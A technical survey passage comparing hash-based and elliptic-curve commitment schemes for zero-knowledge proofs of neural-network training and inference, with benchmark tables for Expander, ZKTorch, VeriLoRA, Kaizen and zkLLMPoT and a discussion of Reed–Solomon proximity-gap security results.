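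Hirner and colleagues show that memory access can badly slow down a linear-time code. On a server CPU, the public Orion software took about 463 seconds to commit to a polynomial with 2²⁸ coefficients and prove one evaluation. The commitment took 334 seconds, including 278 for encoding. The opening took 9 seconds and Virgo took 119.

The sparse graphs cause this by making the prover read and write memory in random order. Hirner and colleagues used an FPGA (a reprogrammable chip) whose memory delivered 13.9 GB/s per channel for consecutive reads but only 4.3 GB/s for random ones. They halved the memory traffic by reversing the direction of the graphs so that each result is written only once and in order. They also generated the graphs on the chip as needed, since storing them would take up to 1.1 GB.

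| Time to commit to 2²⁴ entries | Server CPU | FPGA |
|---|---|---|
| Building the graphs | 2.0 s | none |
| Encoding | 10.1 s | 75 ms |
| Hashing the columns | 2.7 s | 2.6 ms |
| Combining the hashes | 0.03 s | 1.3 ms |

These measurements use 128-bit field elements, so the CPU times do not predict those for Mersenne31. At 2²⁸ coefficients, the FPGA sped up the commitment by a factor of 264 and the opening by a factor of 65. The complete proof became only 3.85 times faster because Virgo still ran on the CPU. More hash units would shorten a step that is already fast, and more arithmetic units for encoding would have to wait for memory.

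Openings can take longer than commitments. *The Definitive CSP* (2026), a working document on proofs for phones and laptops, reports measurements of a WHIR-based prover over KoalaBear. In the larger of two Keccak tests on a laptop, the commitment took 0.5 seconds, the opening 1.5 seconds and the rest of the proof 0.15 seconds. The opening's longer time may be partly because elements are larger after the first fold. A training prover can spread the opening over many tensors, but estimates of proving time still need to include it.

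### Choosing the hash function

BLAKE3 and SHA-256 work on bits, using additions, XORs and rotations that processors perform quickly, while Poseidon2 works on field elements. Each Poseidon2 call takes in eight new Mersenne31 elements, or 32 bytes, and needs around 400 multiplications. Hashing the 2²⁵ encoded elements in the matrix layout takes 4.2 million calls, or about 1.7 billion multiplications, four times as many as the longer transform needs.

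At one nanosecond per multiplication, Poseidon2 would take about 1.7 seconds on a single CPU thread. BLAKE3 would take about 0.1 seconds at the 52.7 ns per 64 bytes given earlier. Vector instructions speed up both, so the ratio may differ considerably on a well-tuned prover. But for a single proof, a bit-oriented hash is the natural choice.

Poseidon2 is attractive when a second proof has to check the first, as when a trainer compresses a chain of step proofs into one certificate. The outer proof must then include every hash the verifier would compute. With 256 queries and a tree of 21 levels, that is about 5,400 hashes for the first tree alone. Poseidon2 needs about 2 million multiplications for these hashes, and the proof system handles multiplications directly. A single BLAKE3 block involves about 7,000 exclusive-or operations on individual bits, so the same checks would need 39 million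 of them, plus additions with carries. Lookups can process several bits at once, and a16z crypto expects fast binary-field provers such as Binius to reduce this work substantially. Until then, the choice between the two hashes depends on how many step proofs the trainer needs to compress.

### The price of equal security

Suppose the test reliably rejects any data that differs from every valid encoding in more than a fraction δ of positions. A false proof then survives each query with probability at most 1 − δ, so a larger δ means fewer queries. Mathematicians have proved that δ can be almost 1 − √ρ, where ρ is the rate. Many projects instead assumed it could be almost 1 − ρ. The following table shows the number of queries needed for 128 bits of security under each limit, and the encoding work for the same tensor of 2²⁴ entries. It ignores the small margin that δ needs below each limit.

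| Rate | Encoded data | Transform steps | Queries, proven limit | Queries, assumed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 128 MiB | 0.42 billion | 256 | 128 |
| 1/4 | 256 MiB | 0.87 billion | 128 | 64 |
| 1/8 | 512 MiB | 1.8 billion | 86 | 43 |
| 1/16 | 1 GiB | 3.8 billion | 64 | 32 |

Lowering the rate from 1/2 to 1/16 cuts the number of queries by three quarters but takes eight times the memory and nine times the transform steps. Using more queries mainly enlarges the proof. In the tree with 16 elements per leaf, each query adds a 64-byte leaf and 21 hashes, or about 0.7 kB. An additional 128 queries add 94 kB from this tree, while the prover only looks up about 2,700 hashes it has already computed. Rate 1/2 is therefore the sensible starting point for a gradient step, where prover time and memory are the scarce resources.

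Grinding reduces the number of queries needed. Before deriving the query positions, the prover must find a number that, when hashed with the proof so far, gives an output starting with, say, 20 zero bits. An honest prover does this once, but a cheater has to repeat it for each new attempt. A 20-bit search takes about a million hashes, or 0.06 seconds on one core, and replaces 40 queries at rate 1/2. Each further bit doubles the work and saves only two more queries, so grinding soon stops being worthwhile.

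More queries or grinding cannot make up for an extension field that is too small. *The Definitive CSP* notes that one of its KoalaBear provers reached only 100 bits of security and needed a degree-5 extension for 128. Elements then grow from 16 to 20 bytes, and a schoolbook multiplication takes 25 base-field multiplications instead of 16. The project also changed the WHIR parameters of ProveKit, a prover over a 254-bit field, to match the 100-bit systems, and performance changed negligibly. This fits the pattern in the table, because in a large field the change mainly affects the queries.

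Hiding the weights also adds work for the prover. Every query reveals some encoded values, so the prover adds at least as many random coefficients to each row as there are queries. With rows of 4,096 entries and 256 queries, that is about 6% more data. Transform lengths are usually powers of two, and a longer row could double the transform, so the prover should reserve 256 of the existing places in each row for the random values. It also adds a random row to mask the combination it sends, and masks the sumcheck messages. The WHIR-based provers in the 2025 tests for *The Definitive CSP* did none of this, so their times slightly understate how long a private proof would take.

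### The proximity-gap results

The proximity gaps conjecture included the assumption that δ could approach 1 − ρ. In November 2025, *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) showed that this assumption was false, disproving versions of the conjecture that the parameters of FRI, STIR and WHIR relied on. Two other papers reached similar results in the same week. The three papers showed that some choices of δ are unsafe, but they did not break FRI or WHIR themselves. They left open whether δ is safe in the wide range between the proven limit and the unsafe region.

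Mohnblatt (2025) worked out in *Proximity Gaps* that returning existing systems to proven parameters roughly doubles proof size and verifier time, which is consistent with the last two columns of the table. Moving only to the nearest unrefuted values adds at most 2–3%. Prover time hardly changes in either case, because it depends mostly on the rate.

Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck (2026), in *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity*, gave a simple counterexample to such gaps when the evaluation points form a multiplicative subgroup of a prime field, as they normally do in BabyBear and KoalaBear provers. WHIR relies on a stronger property, mutual correlated agreement. Haböck (2025), in *A note on mutual correlated agreement for Reed-Solomon codes*, outlined how to extend the existing proof method to this property.

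The most encouraging result is from Jeronimo (2026), who proved in *Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* that δ can be 1 − ρ − γ for any fixed γ > 0 if the code is long enough. This is consistent with the counterexamples, because their gap to 1 − ρ shrinks as the code grows. The theorem doesn't yet justify using fewer queries in practice, because it gives no practical bound for a code of length 2²⁵, its error is small only over a very large field, and it covers prime fields, whereas small-field provers draw their challenges from extension fields.

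Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi (2026) survey the unsettled questions in *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement*, including some for which the Ethereum Foundation has offered a prize. CryptoSlate reports that the foundation's target for the end of 2026 is 128 bits of provable security with proofs of at most 300 kB. That limit leaves a blockchain little room for additional queries, which lengthen the proof. A trainer who stores one proof per gradient step can more easily accept an additional hundred kilobytes or so, and has good reason to use the proven parameters if the records must remain convincing for years.

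## Measurements of both approaches on the same network

By the estimates for a tensor of 2²⁴ entries, the hash-based commitment takes the prover much less work than the curve-based one, but the rest of the proof can narrow or widen the gap. A direct test would run the same network through two provers that differ only in how they commit. Xia and colleagues list such a test on full AI workloads as an open problem. They found no public hash-based prover that could run a large language model from start to finish, so they compared the two approaches on a single transformer block.

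### One transformer block in Expander

Expander, an open-source prover from the company Polyhedra, lets the user swap the commitment while keeping the chained sumchecks. Xia and colleagues ran it on a 192-core CPU server and took the median of three runs for each commitment:

| Commitment | Field | Proving time | Peak memory | Proof size | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyrax | BN254 scalars | 13.5 s | 5.80 GB | 0.94 MB | 5.8 s |
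| KZG | BN254 scalars | 14.2 s | 5.80 GB | 0.88 MB | 6.1 s |
| Orion (hash-based) | Mersenne31 | 9.26 s | 5.92 GB | 6.25 MB | 2.4 s |

The quantum-safe version took 31% less time than Hyrax and 35% less than KZG, which lowers the overhead ratio by the same proportions.

Committing and opening took at most 5.5% of the proving time, so speeding them up explains little of this saving. Even if Hyrax spent the full 5.5%, or 0.74 seconds, on these steps and Orion spent no time on them, the difference would account for only 18% of the 4.24 seconds saved. The same calculation for KZG gives 16%. The sumchecks took 80–85% of the proving time, or 10.8 to 11.5 seconds with Hyrax and 7.4 to 7.9 seconds with Orion, so most of the saving must come from them. Sumcheck involves no curve operations, so it probably ran faster because the field is smaller.

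The two curve-based versions support the same conclusion, since they share a field and their times differ by only 5%. KZG was slower even though, according to Polyhedra's *Expander & ECC Prover Update*, it can commit to a short tensor directly, while Hyrax has to pad it with zeros.

One more run, using a hash-based commitment over BN254's 254-bit field, would separate the two effects. This combination is practical because the hash-based prover Ligetron already works over that field, according to the *Benchmarks Report* (2026), which compares 15 proof systems on consumer hardware. A time close to 13 seconds would confirm that the saving comes from the field.

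A saving of one third is modest, given how much less work a 31-bit multiplication takes. This may be partly because the prover spends time on tasks that don't depend on the field, such as reading the circuit description. It also has to switch to an extension field early on, because of the random challenges. In addition, a CPU gains less from small fields than a GPU does. The *Benchmarks Report* cites tests by the mobile-proving project Mopro in which Apple GPUs had over 100 times as much throughput in Mersenne31 as in BN254.

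The small-field run may also have done more work. Xia and colleagues label its field "M31×16", which presumably means that the CPU handles sixteen elements at once, the most that fit in a 512-bit vector register. They do not say whether the sixteen elements were parts of one block or came from sixteen separate inputs. If they came from separate inputs, the hash-based version proved sixteen times as much in less time, and its advantage per input would be far greater than a third.

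The small-field run used 2% more memory than the BN254 run, even though a Mersenne31 element is an eighth as long as a BN254 element. This may be partly because the small-field version packs sixteen elements together, and these take up 64 bytes, twice as much as one BN254 element. Data that both versions store in the same form would also narrow any difference in memory use. In Polyhedra's tests on the image-recognition network VGG, the prover used less than 8 GB, of which the network and its witness took more than 3 GB. Small fields may therefore still save memory in other cases, despite the similar peaks in the table.

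### Proof size, verification and what training would add

The commitment scheme has its clearest effect on proof size. A KZG opening for a tensor is at most a few dozen curve points, so nearly all of the 0.88 MB must be sumcheck messages. Those messages should take no more space in a smaller field, so Orion's opening would account for more than 5 MB. One opening can serve many tensors, so the proof for a whole model need not include this much data for every block.

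Verification took 43% as long as proving with the curve-based commitments and 26% as long with Orion. Both are slow for a single block, and a verifier who had the weights could probably rerun the block in less time. At this scale, the proof is therefore useful mainly because it keeps the weights private. A trainer could shorten verification by wrapping the proof in a second one, but this would add to the prover's work.

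Xia and colleagues don't state the block's dimensions or the security level of each run. The *Benchmarks Report* gives a reason to ask about the security level. Only two of its 15 systems, ProveKit and Ligetron, combined quantum safety, 128-bit security and a hidden witness. Expander was among the quantum-safe systems, so the version in that benchmark must have lacked 128-bit security or a hidden witness. Adding what was missing would use up some of the time saved by the small field.

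The test also has no backward pass or weight update, and its proving times exclude commitments to fixed weights. These omissions reduce the time spent on commitments. In full training, commitments would probably take more than 5.5% of proving time, and the choice between curves and hashes would then matter more than it did for this block.

### A prover that spends most of its time on commitments

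*ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) describes a compiler that breaks a model into small standard operations and proves each one with its own protocol. These protocols need commitments to their inputs and outputs, so the prover makes KZG commitments to every tensor in the network, including intermediate ones. Expander's chained sumchecks, by contrast, let the prover leave many of the intermediate tensors uncommitted.

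Xia and colleagues ran ZKTorch on a CPU with a block from a multilayer perceptron, a simple network of linear layers and activation functions. The proof took 400 seconds and 47.8 GB of memory. Commitments took 56.3% of that time, about 225 seconds, and generating the witness took another 14%.

These shares put an upper limit on what a faster commitment can achieve. If committing took no time at all, ZKTorch would finish in 175 seconds. The table compares this limit with those for Expander and for DeepProve, a prover that combines chained sumchecks with a variant of KZG and that Xia and colleagues ran on a GPU with a 270-million-parameter language model:

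| Prover | Share of proving time | Largest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Expander | 1.6–5.5% (commitment and opening) | 1.02–1.06 times |
| DeepProve | 23–34% (commitment and opening) | 1.3–1.5 times |
| ZKTorch | 56.3% (commitment only) | 2.3 times |

The limits assume that everything else stays the same, including the field. A hash-based commitment would also allow a smaller field, and in Expander the smaller field mattered more than the commitment.

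Replacing KZG in ZKTorch would require a redesign, however. The prover proves each operation separately, then merges the proofs by adding them with random weights. This is efficient because KZG commitments, unlike hash roots, are homomorphic. Merging also gives ZKTorch its main advantage over Expander, a proof of only 14.9 kB that takes 0.07 seconds to verify. A quantum-safe version would need another way to combine the proofs, and the result would probably be larger.

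### Six proof systems on the same perceptrons

An earlier comparison, *The Cost of Intelligence* (Cao, Cosby and colleagues, 2023), covers more systems but controls fewer conditions. It tests six proof systems on a common set of multilayer perceptrons. The team, then at the startup Modulus Labs, released the paper in January 2023. It appeared in the Cryptology ePrint Archive only in May 2026, so its archive number makes it look much newer than it is.

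| System | Cryptography | How it represents the computation |
|---|---|---|
| Groth16 | elliptic curves | list of constraints |
| Gemini | elliptic curves | list of constraints |
| Halo2 | elliptic curves | table of values with custom rules and lookups |
| zkCNN | elliptic curves | chained sumchecks |
| Winterfell | hashes | execution trace |
| Plonky2 | hashes | table of values with custom rules and lookups |

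Mopro's *Client-Side GPU Acceleration for ZK* classifies the better-known systems in the same way.

Cao and colleagues measured how proof time and memory grew as the perceptrons became larger and deeper. The results help in choosing among the six programs as they stood in 2023, but they cannot isolate the effect of the cryptography. Winterfell and zkCNN, for example, differ in their commitment, field and method of describing a layer. The hash-based systems also predate most of the move to 31-bit fields, and Plonky2 works over the 64-bit Goldilocks field.

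Perceptron tests are also a poor guide to the cost of proving a gradient step. A perceptron that processes one input does one multiplication per weight, so a prover that writes out every product does roughly as much work as one that uses sumcheck. With a batch of 2,048 tokens, sumcheck has a large advantage, so a ranking from the perceptron test could easily change.

The paper's best-known conclusion about overhead contains an error. For a small perceptron, Cao and colleagues give about 0.008 seconds for the forward pass and 0.6 seconds for a proof with zkCNN's method, and call this roughly a 1,000-fold increase. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that the two times differ by a factor of 75. The 1,000-fold figure therefore overstates the overhead of that proof by a factor of about 13. When noze recalculated the paper's cost equations, the ratio was again 75, but the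 absolute values were off by a factor of ten.

### SNARK and STARK versions of a fine-tuning proof

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* compares the two approaches on LoRA training steps. Its SNARK version works over a field of about 255 bits and uses a pair of matching elliptic curves to compress the chain of step proofs. Its STARK version compresses the chain with a hash-based folding scheme.

| | SNARK version | STARK version |
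|---|---|---|
| Verifying one step | 7.6 ms | 5.1 ms |
| Verifying a certificate for 10,000 steps | 132 ms | 118 ms |
| Verifying the final certificate | 181 ms | 169 ms |
| Size of the final certificate | 4.1 MB | 5.7 MB |

As in the Expander test, the hash-based proof was larger and faster to verify. The sizes differed by a factor of only 1.4, instead of about 7, possibly because both versions compress their proofs recursively.

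The paper's only comparison of proving times is that the STARK version has "faster provers on GPU-heavy nodes", with no ratio given. The paper reports 16.8 seconds per step at LoRA rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16, with peak memory of 23.6 and 37.9 GB, but does not specify which version these figures are for. They probably belong to the SNARK version, because the table with the 16.8-second figure also lists a verification time of 181 ms. The breakdown of proving time cannot be used to compare the versions either, because it combines MSMs and the hash-based FRI test in a single category that makes up about 30% of the total.

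The paper does not name the model, its size, the proof library or the field of the STARK version. Without the model's size, nobody can convert 16.8 seconds into an overhead ratio or compare it with another prover. Some of the other details are hard to reconcile:

- The training set has 200,000 examples and the batch size is 64, which makes 3,125 steps per epoch. The paper's epoch certificates cover 10,000 steps.
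- For a step with one attention block and moderate sequence lengths, the paper estimates a few million constraints. With 64 sequences of 2,048 tokens, a single attention head produces up to 268 million scores, and the proof has to account for all of them.

The verification and proof-size figures are plausible for proofs of this kind, but the proving times are not a sound basis for an estimate.

### Newer benchmarks with other workloads

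More recent benchmarks control the hardware and the task better, although most of them prove hashes and signatures instead of neural networks. The *Benchmarks Report* ran its 15 systems on the same eight-core Apple M1 computer with 16 GB of memory:

| Task | Curve-based | Hash-based |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 hash of 2,048 bytes | Spartan2 (Hyrax): 0.52 s, 1.9 GB | Expander: 0.54 s, 7 GB; Binius: 0.10 s, 0.16 GB |
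| ECDSA signature | Barretenberg (KZG): 1.14 s | ProveKit (WHIR): 2.35 s |

On the hashing task, Expander was no faster than a curve-based sumcheck prover despite its small field, and it used almost four times the memory. Binius was five times as fast as either, because its binary field suits the bit operations in SHA-256. On the signature task, ProveKit took twice as long as Barretenberg. ProveKit commits with hashes but works over a 254-bit field, so the result is consistent with the view that quantum-safe provers are fast mostly because they use small fields. This evidence is weak because the two programs differ in many other ways.

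Hulek, Peresini and Homoliak (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Contract-Validated Benchmarking of Zero-Knowledge Proving Systems*, found that with eight CPU cores, the hash-based provers Plonky3 and Winterfell had the lowest proving times and memory use across the tasks. The curve-based Groth16 produced the smallest proofs, at under a kilobyte. Hulek and colleagues conclude that no family of provers is best by every measure.

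Differences in software can easily exceed those in the Expander test. *ZKPerf* (Alluri, 2025) tested four proof frameworks and two virtual machines on four tasks, including an image classifier and a recommendation model. The speed of the same protocol varied by a factor of seven depending on how a framework implemented MSMs and Fourier transforms. Frameworks with the same lookup protocol differed by up to a factor of ten as the number of lookups grew. The prover that was fastest for signatures took 6.7 times as long on the image classifier as the fastest prover for that task. We could therefore infer almost nothing about the cryptography of two unrelated programs from a difference of one third between them. The Expander result is stronger evidence because all three versions share most of their code.

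### Conditions for a fair comparison

A comparison of curve-based and hash-based provers for a gradient step should meet the following conditions:

1. Both provers prove the same statement, with the same layer sizes, batch, backward pass and weight update. Hulek and colleagues have a separate program check that every system proves the same public claim. Similar labels are not enough. The hash function Poseidon works on field elements, so a hash of sixteen elements covers 62 bytes over Mersenne31 and 508 bytes over BN254.

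2. Both use the same number format and rounding, and the benchmark reports the resulting accuracy. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, raising the precision from 12 to 20 fractional bits increased the proving time from 15.6 to 18.9 seconds per step. A looser limit on the error in softmax reduced the time from 16.8 to 15.0 seconds.

3. The hash-based prover runs over the curve's own field as well as over a small one. The difference between these two runs measures the effect of the field, and the difference between the large-field run and the curve-based prover measures the effect of the commitment.

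4. Both run on the same hardware with the same number of cores and the same memory limit, and the benchmark gives peak memory alongside time. noze notes that the startup Attestable published a rate of 53 tokens per second for its language-model prover on one H100 GPU, but neither the total proving time nor the memory required.

5. Both reach the same security level and hide the witness. In the *Benchmarks Report*, six of the 15 systems had only 96 to 100 bits of security, and seven did not hide the witness. For hash-based provers, the benchmark should also identify the assumption behind the number. *Benchmarking ZKP Development Frameworks* ran Plonky2 with 28 queries, a rate of 1/8 and 16 bits of grinding. Under the assumed limit for such codes, each query adds 3 bits, for a total of 100. Under the proven limit it adds 1.5, and the total is only 58.

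6. The benchmark states which commitments it counts as one-off setup and which it includes in the proving time of each step.

7. Both times include recursion, or neither does. In the benchmarks from Starknet, the times for the provers SP1, RISC Zero and OpenVM include merging all their partial proofs into one. The step times in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* do not. There, four GPUs took another 8.7 minutes to merge 10,000 step proofs, while producing those proofs one after another at 16.8 seconds each would take almost 47 hours.

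## Measured time and memory for gradient steps

No two published training provers meet all of these conditions. Measurements of complete gradient steps come from separate systems that differ in network, hardware and number format. Most of these systems use elliptic curves. The main exception is Kaizen, an early prover for image-recognition networks that uses hash-based commitments.

### The first proofs of training

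The first practical proofs of training, in 2023, covered only logistic regression, a model with a single layer of weights. *zkLLMPoT* reports a re-run of one of these protocols on a model with about 1,000 parameters. The prover took 3,690 seconds to commit and 600 seconds to prove, and the proof was 350 MB.

*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) extended proofs of training to deep networks with ReLU activations. Its prover runs on a GPU and uses Hyrax commitments. For a network with 10 million parameters and a batch of 64, it proves a training step in under a second. An announcement of the first version, published by the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2023), gives a time of under a minute and a proof of under 20 kB for a 16-layer network with 200 million parameters.

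Much of zkDL's speed comes from proving the layers in parallel, which reduces both proving time and proof size by a factor of the network's depth. This is possible because the trainer has already computed every layer by the time the proof starts. ReLU keeps a value in the forward pass, and its gradient in the backward pass, only when its input is positive, so zkDL's special protocol for ReLU can use a single committed sign bit for both passes.

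*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, in which the prover publishes a commitment to the new weights after every training step, along with one proof that covers the run so far. To produce this proof, the prover proves the new step with chained sumchecks and shows that the previous proof was valid. Proof size and verification time therefore don't grow with the number of training steps.

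The preprint reports a test of Kaizen on VGG-11, an image-recognition network, with 10 million parameters and a batch size of 16. Proving each step took 22 minutes, 43 times faster than with generic recursive proofs, which would have needed almost 16 hours. The proof was 1.36 MB and took 103 milliseconds to verify. For the published version of Kaizen, *zkLLMPoT* reports 882 seconds of proving per step, a proof of 1.63 MB and a verification time of 130 milliseconds. It lists another 218 seconds for commitment, which would bring the total to about 18 minutes.

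Kaizen uses Orion, the hash-based commitment scheme in the Expander test, so its results are the most important measurement of quantum-safe proofs of training so far. They are less informative about small fields, because the public Orion software uses 128-bit field elements and Kaizen may do the same.

Den Hollander and Slamanig (2024) recount two revisions to Orion since its publication in 2022. One corrected how the scheme hides the witness, and the other followed the discovery that Orion was unsound, meaning that a cheating prover could get a false claim accepted. A version of Kaizen with a fully repaired Orion commitment could be slower or faster than the published one.

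ZKAudit, also from 2024, uses a training proof as the basis for later audits. The trainer commits to the dataset and the weights, proves that training on the dataset produced the weights, and can then prove selected properties of either without revealing the rest. According to *zkLLMPoT*, proving one training step on MobileNet v2, an image network with 3.5 million parameters, takes 328 seconds. The proof is 9 kB, a small size typical of curve-based systems, and takes 6 milliseconds to verify.

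### Low-rank fine-tuning of large language models

The next large increase in model size came from LoRA. Liao and colleagues tested zkLoRA, later published as VeriLoRA, on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. It uses Hyrax commitments on the curve BLS12-381. Each batch was a single text sample, and LoRA trained thin matrices beside only the value projection matrix in each layer's attention mechanism. The prover took 122 to 249 seconds per step on an A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory.

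Liao and colleagues list a further 156 to 554 seconds for commitments. They describe this work as committing to intermediate computations, which would have to be repeated at every step. However, the size of the commitments suggests that they cover the frozen weights, which the trainer would need to commit to only once. Seven billion weights in rows of 4,096 give about 1.7 million row commitments, or 164 MB at 96 bytes per point, compared with the reported 183 MB for LLaMA-2-7B.

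Xia and two colleagues measured VeriLoRA again in November 2026, also on an 80 GB A100. Their result is not fully independent, because one of them, Taotao Wang, also worked on VeriLoRA.

| Model | Tokens | Proving | Verification | Peak GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 64 | 38.0 s | 11.6 s | 13.6 GB |
| 7B | 512 | 76.1 s | 17.7 s | 18.5 GB |
| 7B | 2,048 | 253 s | 39.7 s | 39.9 GB |
| 13B | 64 | 44.7 s | 12.8 s | 20.6 GB |
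| 13B | 512 | 94.8 s | 20.2 s | 27.2 GB |
| 13B | 2,048 | 327 s | 46.9 s | 56.2 GB |

The verification times are much longer than the 2 to 4 seconds in the original paper. The two tests may differ in input length or in what counts as verification.

Xia and colleagues report cost shares that can be used to divide the 7B times into parts. They give only a range for lookups, so the last two rows are approximate.

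| Part of the 7B proof | 64 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the frozen weights | 11.5 s | 11.5 s |
| Opening intermediate tensors | 6.2 s | 54.6 s |
| Generating the witness | 1.4 s | 40 s |
| Lookups | 10–15 s | 68–99 s |
| New commitments, sumchecks and other work | 4–9 s | 48–78 s |

The time to open the frozen weights does not depend on input length, because the weights stay the same. It also hardly depends on model size, rising only to 12.4 seconds for the 13B model. This suggests that most of the time goes into fixed work for each opening, not into reading the weights. Merging the openings could reduce this time, but at 2,048 tokens they take only 11.5 of the proof's 253 seconds, or less than 5%.

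Most of the remaining time goes to values whose number grows with the input. In attention, every token gets a score for every other token, so 32 times as many tokens produce 1,024 times as many scores. As in zkLLM, each score requires five lookups and commitments to their full-size inverses. Hash-based commitments have their largest estimated advantage on full-size values, so a hash-based prover might help more with long inputs than with short ones.

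VeriLoRA's times warrant caution because it proved a complete fine-tuning step on LLaMA-2-7B in 253 seconds, while zkLLM, a similar curve-based prover, needed 620 seconds for the forward pass alone. VeriLoRA's attention formula may explain the difference. It has a single grid of scores per layer, but LLaMA-2-7B has 32 attention heads, each with its own grid. This may be only simplified notation, which would not affect the times. But if the code follows the formula literally, the prover handles only one thirty-second of the scores, and a complete proof would take considerably longer.

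### Proving differentially private training

VeriDP proves steps of differentially private training, in which the trainer limits the size of each sample's gradient and adds random noise to the total, so that no individual sample has much influence on the model. The proof has to show that the trainer did both. An ordinary step needs only the sum of the gradients over the batch, but the limit applies to each sample separately, so the prover has extra work for every sample.

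Its designers report 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per sample on one CPU core, for networks with up to 11.2 million parameters. At 8.5 seconds, a batch of 64 would take about nine minutes. Xia and colleagues tested smaller networks. A perceptron with 102,000 parameters took 10.6 seconds per step and 0.38 GB of memory, and its proof was 3.9 kB.

Commitments and openings took almost none of VeriDP's time in these tests. Replacing a curve-based commitment with a hash-based one would therefore barely speed it up, unless the new prover also used a smaller field. VeriDP identifies memory, not time, as the main limit on larger networks.

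### Memory limits and layer-by-layer proving

In the tests by Xia and colleagues, the 13B step with 2,048 tokens needed 45.0 GB by the prover's own count and 56.2 GB by external measurement. This is too much for a 40 GB A100, but the step runs on the 80 GB version. Moving data between the GPU, host and disk took at most 8% of proving time wherever they measured it, so a larger card would mainly allow larger proofs rather than speed up existing ones.

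Host memory can run out as well. On a language model of only 270 million parameters, DeepProve, the curve-based inference prover, needed 60 GB for 64 tokens and 260 GB for 1,024. It failed on a 7-billion-parameter model in every configuration Xia and colleagues tried, partly because it could not allocate large enough buffers.

Across all layers, VeriLoRA's prover allocates about 2.9 TB of GPU memory for one step on LLaMA-2-7B. If all of this held 32-byte field elements, it would amount to 92 billion of them, or 13 for every parameter in the model. The prover fits on one card because it works on a small part of the network at a time:

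1. In the forward pass, it computes a layer, commits to the values and proves the layer's operations.
2. It frees the memory and moves to the next layer, which needs only the previous layer's output.
3. In the backward pass, it goes through the layers in reverse order. It needs each layer's activations again, so it has to reload or recompute them.
4. It proves the update of the thin matrices.

The commitment to one layer's output can also serve as the commitment to the next layer's input, which links the separate proofs. The 2.9 TB total comes to about 92 GB for each of the model's 32 layers, which is still too much to hold at once, so the prover also has to free memory within a layer.

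A hash-based prover could work through the layers in the same order, but it would have to reveal encoded data at random positions, which it receives only at the end of the opening. If one opening covers the whole step, the prover must still be able to answer queries about the first layer after it has finished the last, whereas a Hyrax prover can discard a layer's values once it has opened that layer's commitments.

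The following estimates assume that a hash-based prover commits to all 92 billion values over a 31-bit field, at rate 1/2 and with 64-byte leaves:

| What the prover keeps | Memory | Work when the queries arrive |
|---|---|---|
| All encoded data and hash trees | 1.5 TB | look up the answers |
| The original values and the top of each tree | 0.4 TB | encode again and rehash the queried parts |
| Only the input to each layer | about 1 GB | recompute the values, encode again and rehash |

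These figures are rough. The first two estimates are too high because the 2.9 TB includes temporary buffers that a prover would never commit to. On the other hand, lookup inverses and other values that depend on a random challenge need 16 bytes instead of 4. At rate 1/2, their encodings take 32 bytes per value, the same as an unencoded value in a curve field.

The second option looks the most practical. The server in Liao and colleagues' tests had 503 GB of host memory, enough for the original values but not for their encodings. By the earlier GPU estimates, re-encoding the 92 billion values would take about 4 seconds, plus the time to move them to the GPU. The third option would repeat most of the witness generation, which took 40 seconds for the 7B step.

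Song's FlashProve-Next uses a version of the second option. For the language model Qwen3-0.6B, the prover stores 7.62 GB of polynomial coefficients instead of 38.65 GB of encoded data, and computes parts of the encoding as needed. Committing to all 596 million parameters took 94 seconds and less than 4 GB of GPU memory.

The prover could also open each layer separately and discard its data immediately, but the proof would then be much larger. In the Expander test, the hash-based opening for one transformer block was probably more than 5 MB. Thirty-two such openings would add at least 160 MB to each step's proof, not counting the backward pass.

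Recursion needs extra memory because the witness must also cover the thousands of hashes used to check the previous proof. Abbaszadeh and colleagues reduced this work by designing commitments that the prover can aggregate across steps. In the preprint, this and their other techniques used at least 224 times less memory than generic recursion. Without such a reduction, a quantum-safe chain of training proofs might be impossible on ordinary hardware even for a 10-million-parameter network. Pappas and Papadopoulos, two of Kaizen's designers, have since worked on memory directly. In *Hobbit* (2025), they say that the memory needs of succinct proofs almost rule them out for very large computations.

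### Certifying the outcome instead of the steps

*zkLLMPoT* avoids most of this work by auditing only the finished model. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test sequences, so it can't adjust them to suit the test. The proof can cover the model's loss on those sequences or another agreed measure, such as the difference in loss between two groups.

The prover uses Hyrax-style commitments on BLS12-381 and runs on a 40 GB A100. For 512 tokens, the results were as follows:

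| Model | Commitment to weights | Proving | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 175 s | 58.8 s | 17.0 MiB |
| Llama-1.1B | 138 s | 53.2 s | 17.3 MiB |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 206 s | 42.4 s | 19.9 MiB |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 171 s | 41.0 s | 16.9 MiB |

At 13 billion parameters, the proving time was 131 seconds. Verification always took less than half a second. The proving times are sums of separate benchmarks for each type of operation, with some values interpolated, so a complete proof could take longer. Softmax accounted for 56% to 64% of the proving time, while the linear projections took 4 to 6 seconds.

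*zkLLMPoT* saves time by needing only one proof for a whole fine-tuning run. With 512 tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model, VeriLoRA proved a complete fine-tuning step in 94.8 seconds, while *zkLLMPoT* took 131 seconds to prove a forward pass. But a run of 1,000 steps would take VeriLoRA 26 hours to prove, whereas *zkLLMPoT* would need the same 131 seconds plus about half an hour to commit to the weights.

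However, a trainer who used forbidden data or copied another developer's weights could pass the same audit. An outcome certificate can replace step proofs for a buyer who wants to know how well a model performs, but not for a regulator who wants to know how it was produced.

### Time per parameter, sample and token

Dividing the proving time by the number of parameters makes the step provers easier to compare, but the results are misleading unless one also considers what each system proves. The table uses the published time for Kaizen without the separate commitment:

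| System and test | Time per step | Per million parameters | Per million parameters and sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL, batch of 64 | under 1 s | under 0.1 s | under 1.6 ms |
| Kaizen, batch of 16 | 882 s | 87 s | 5.5 s |
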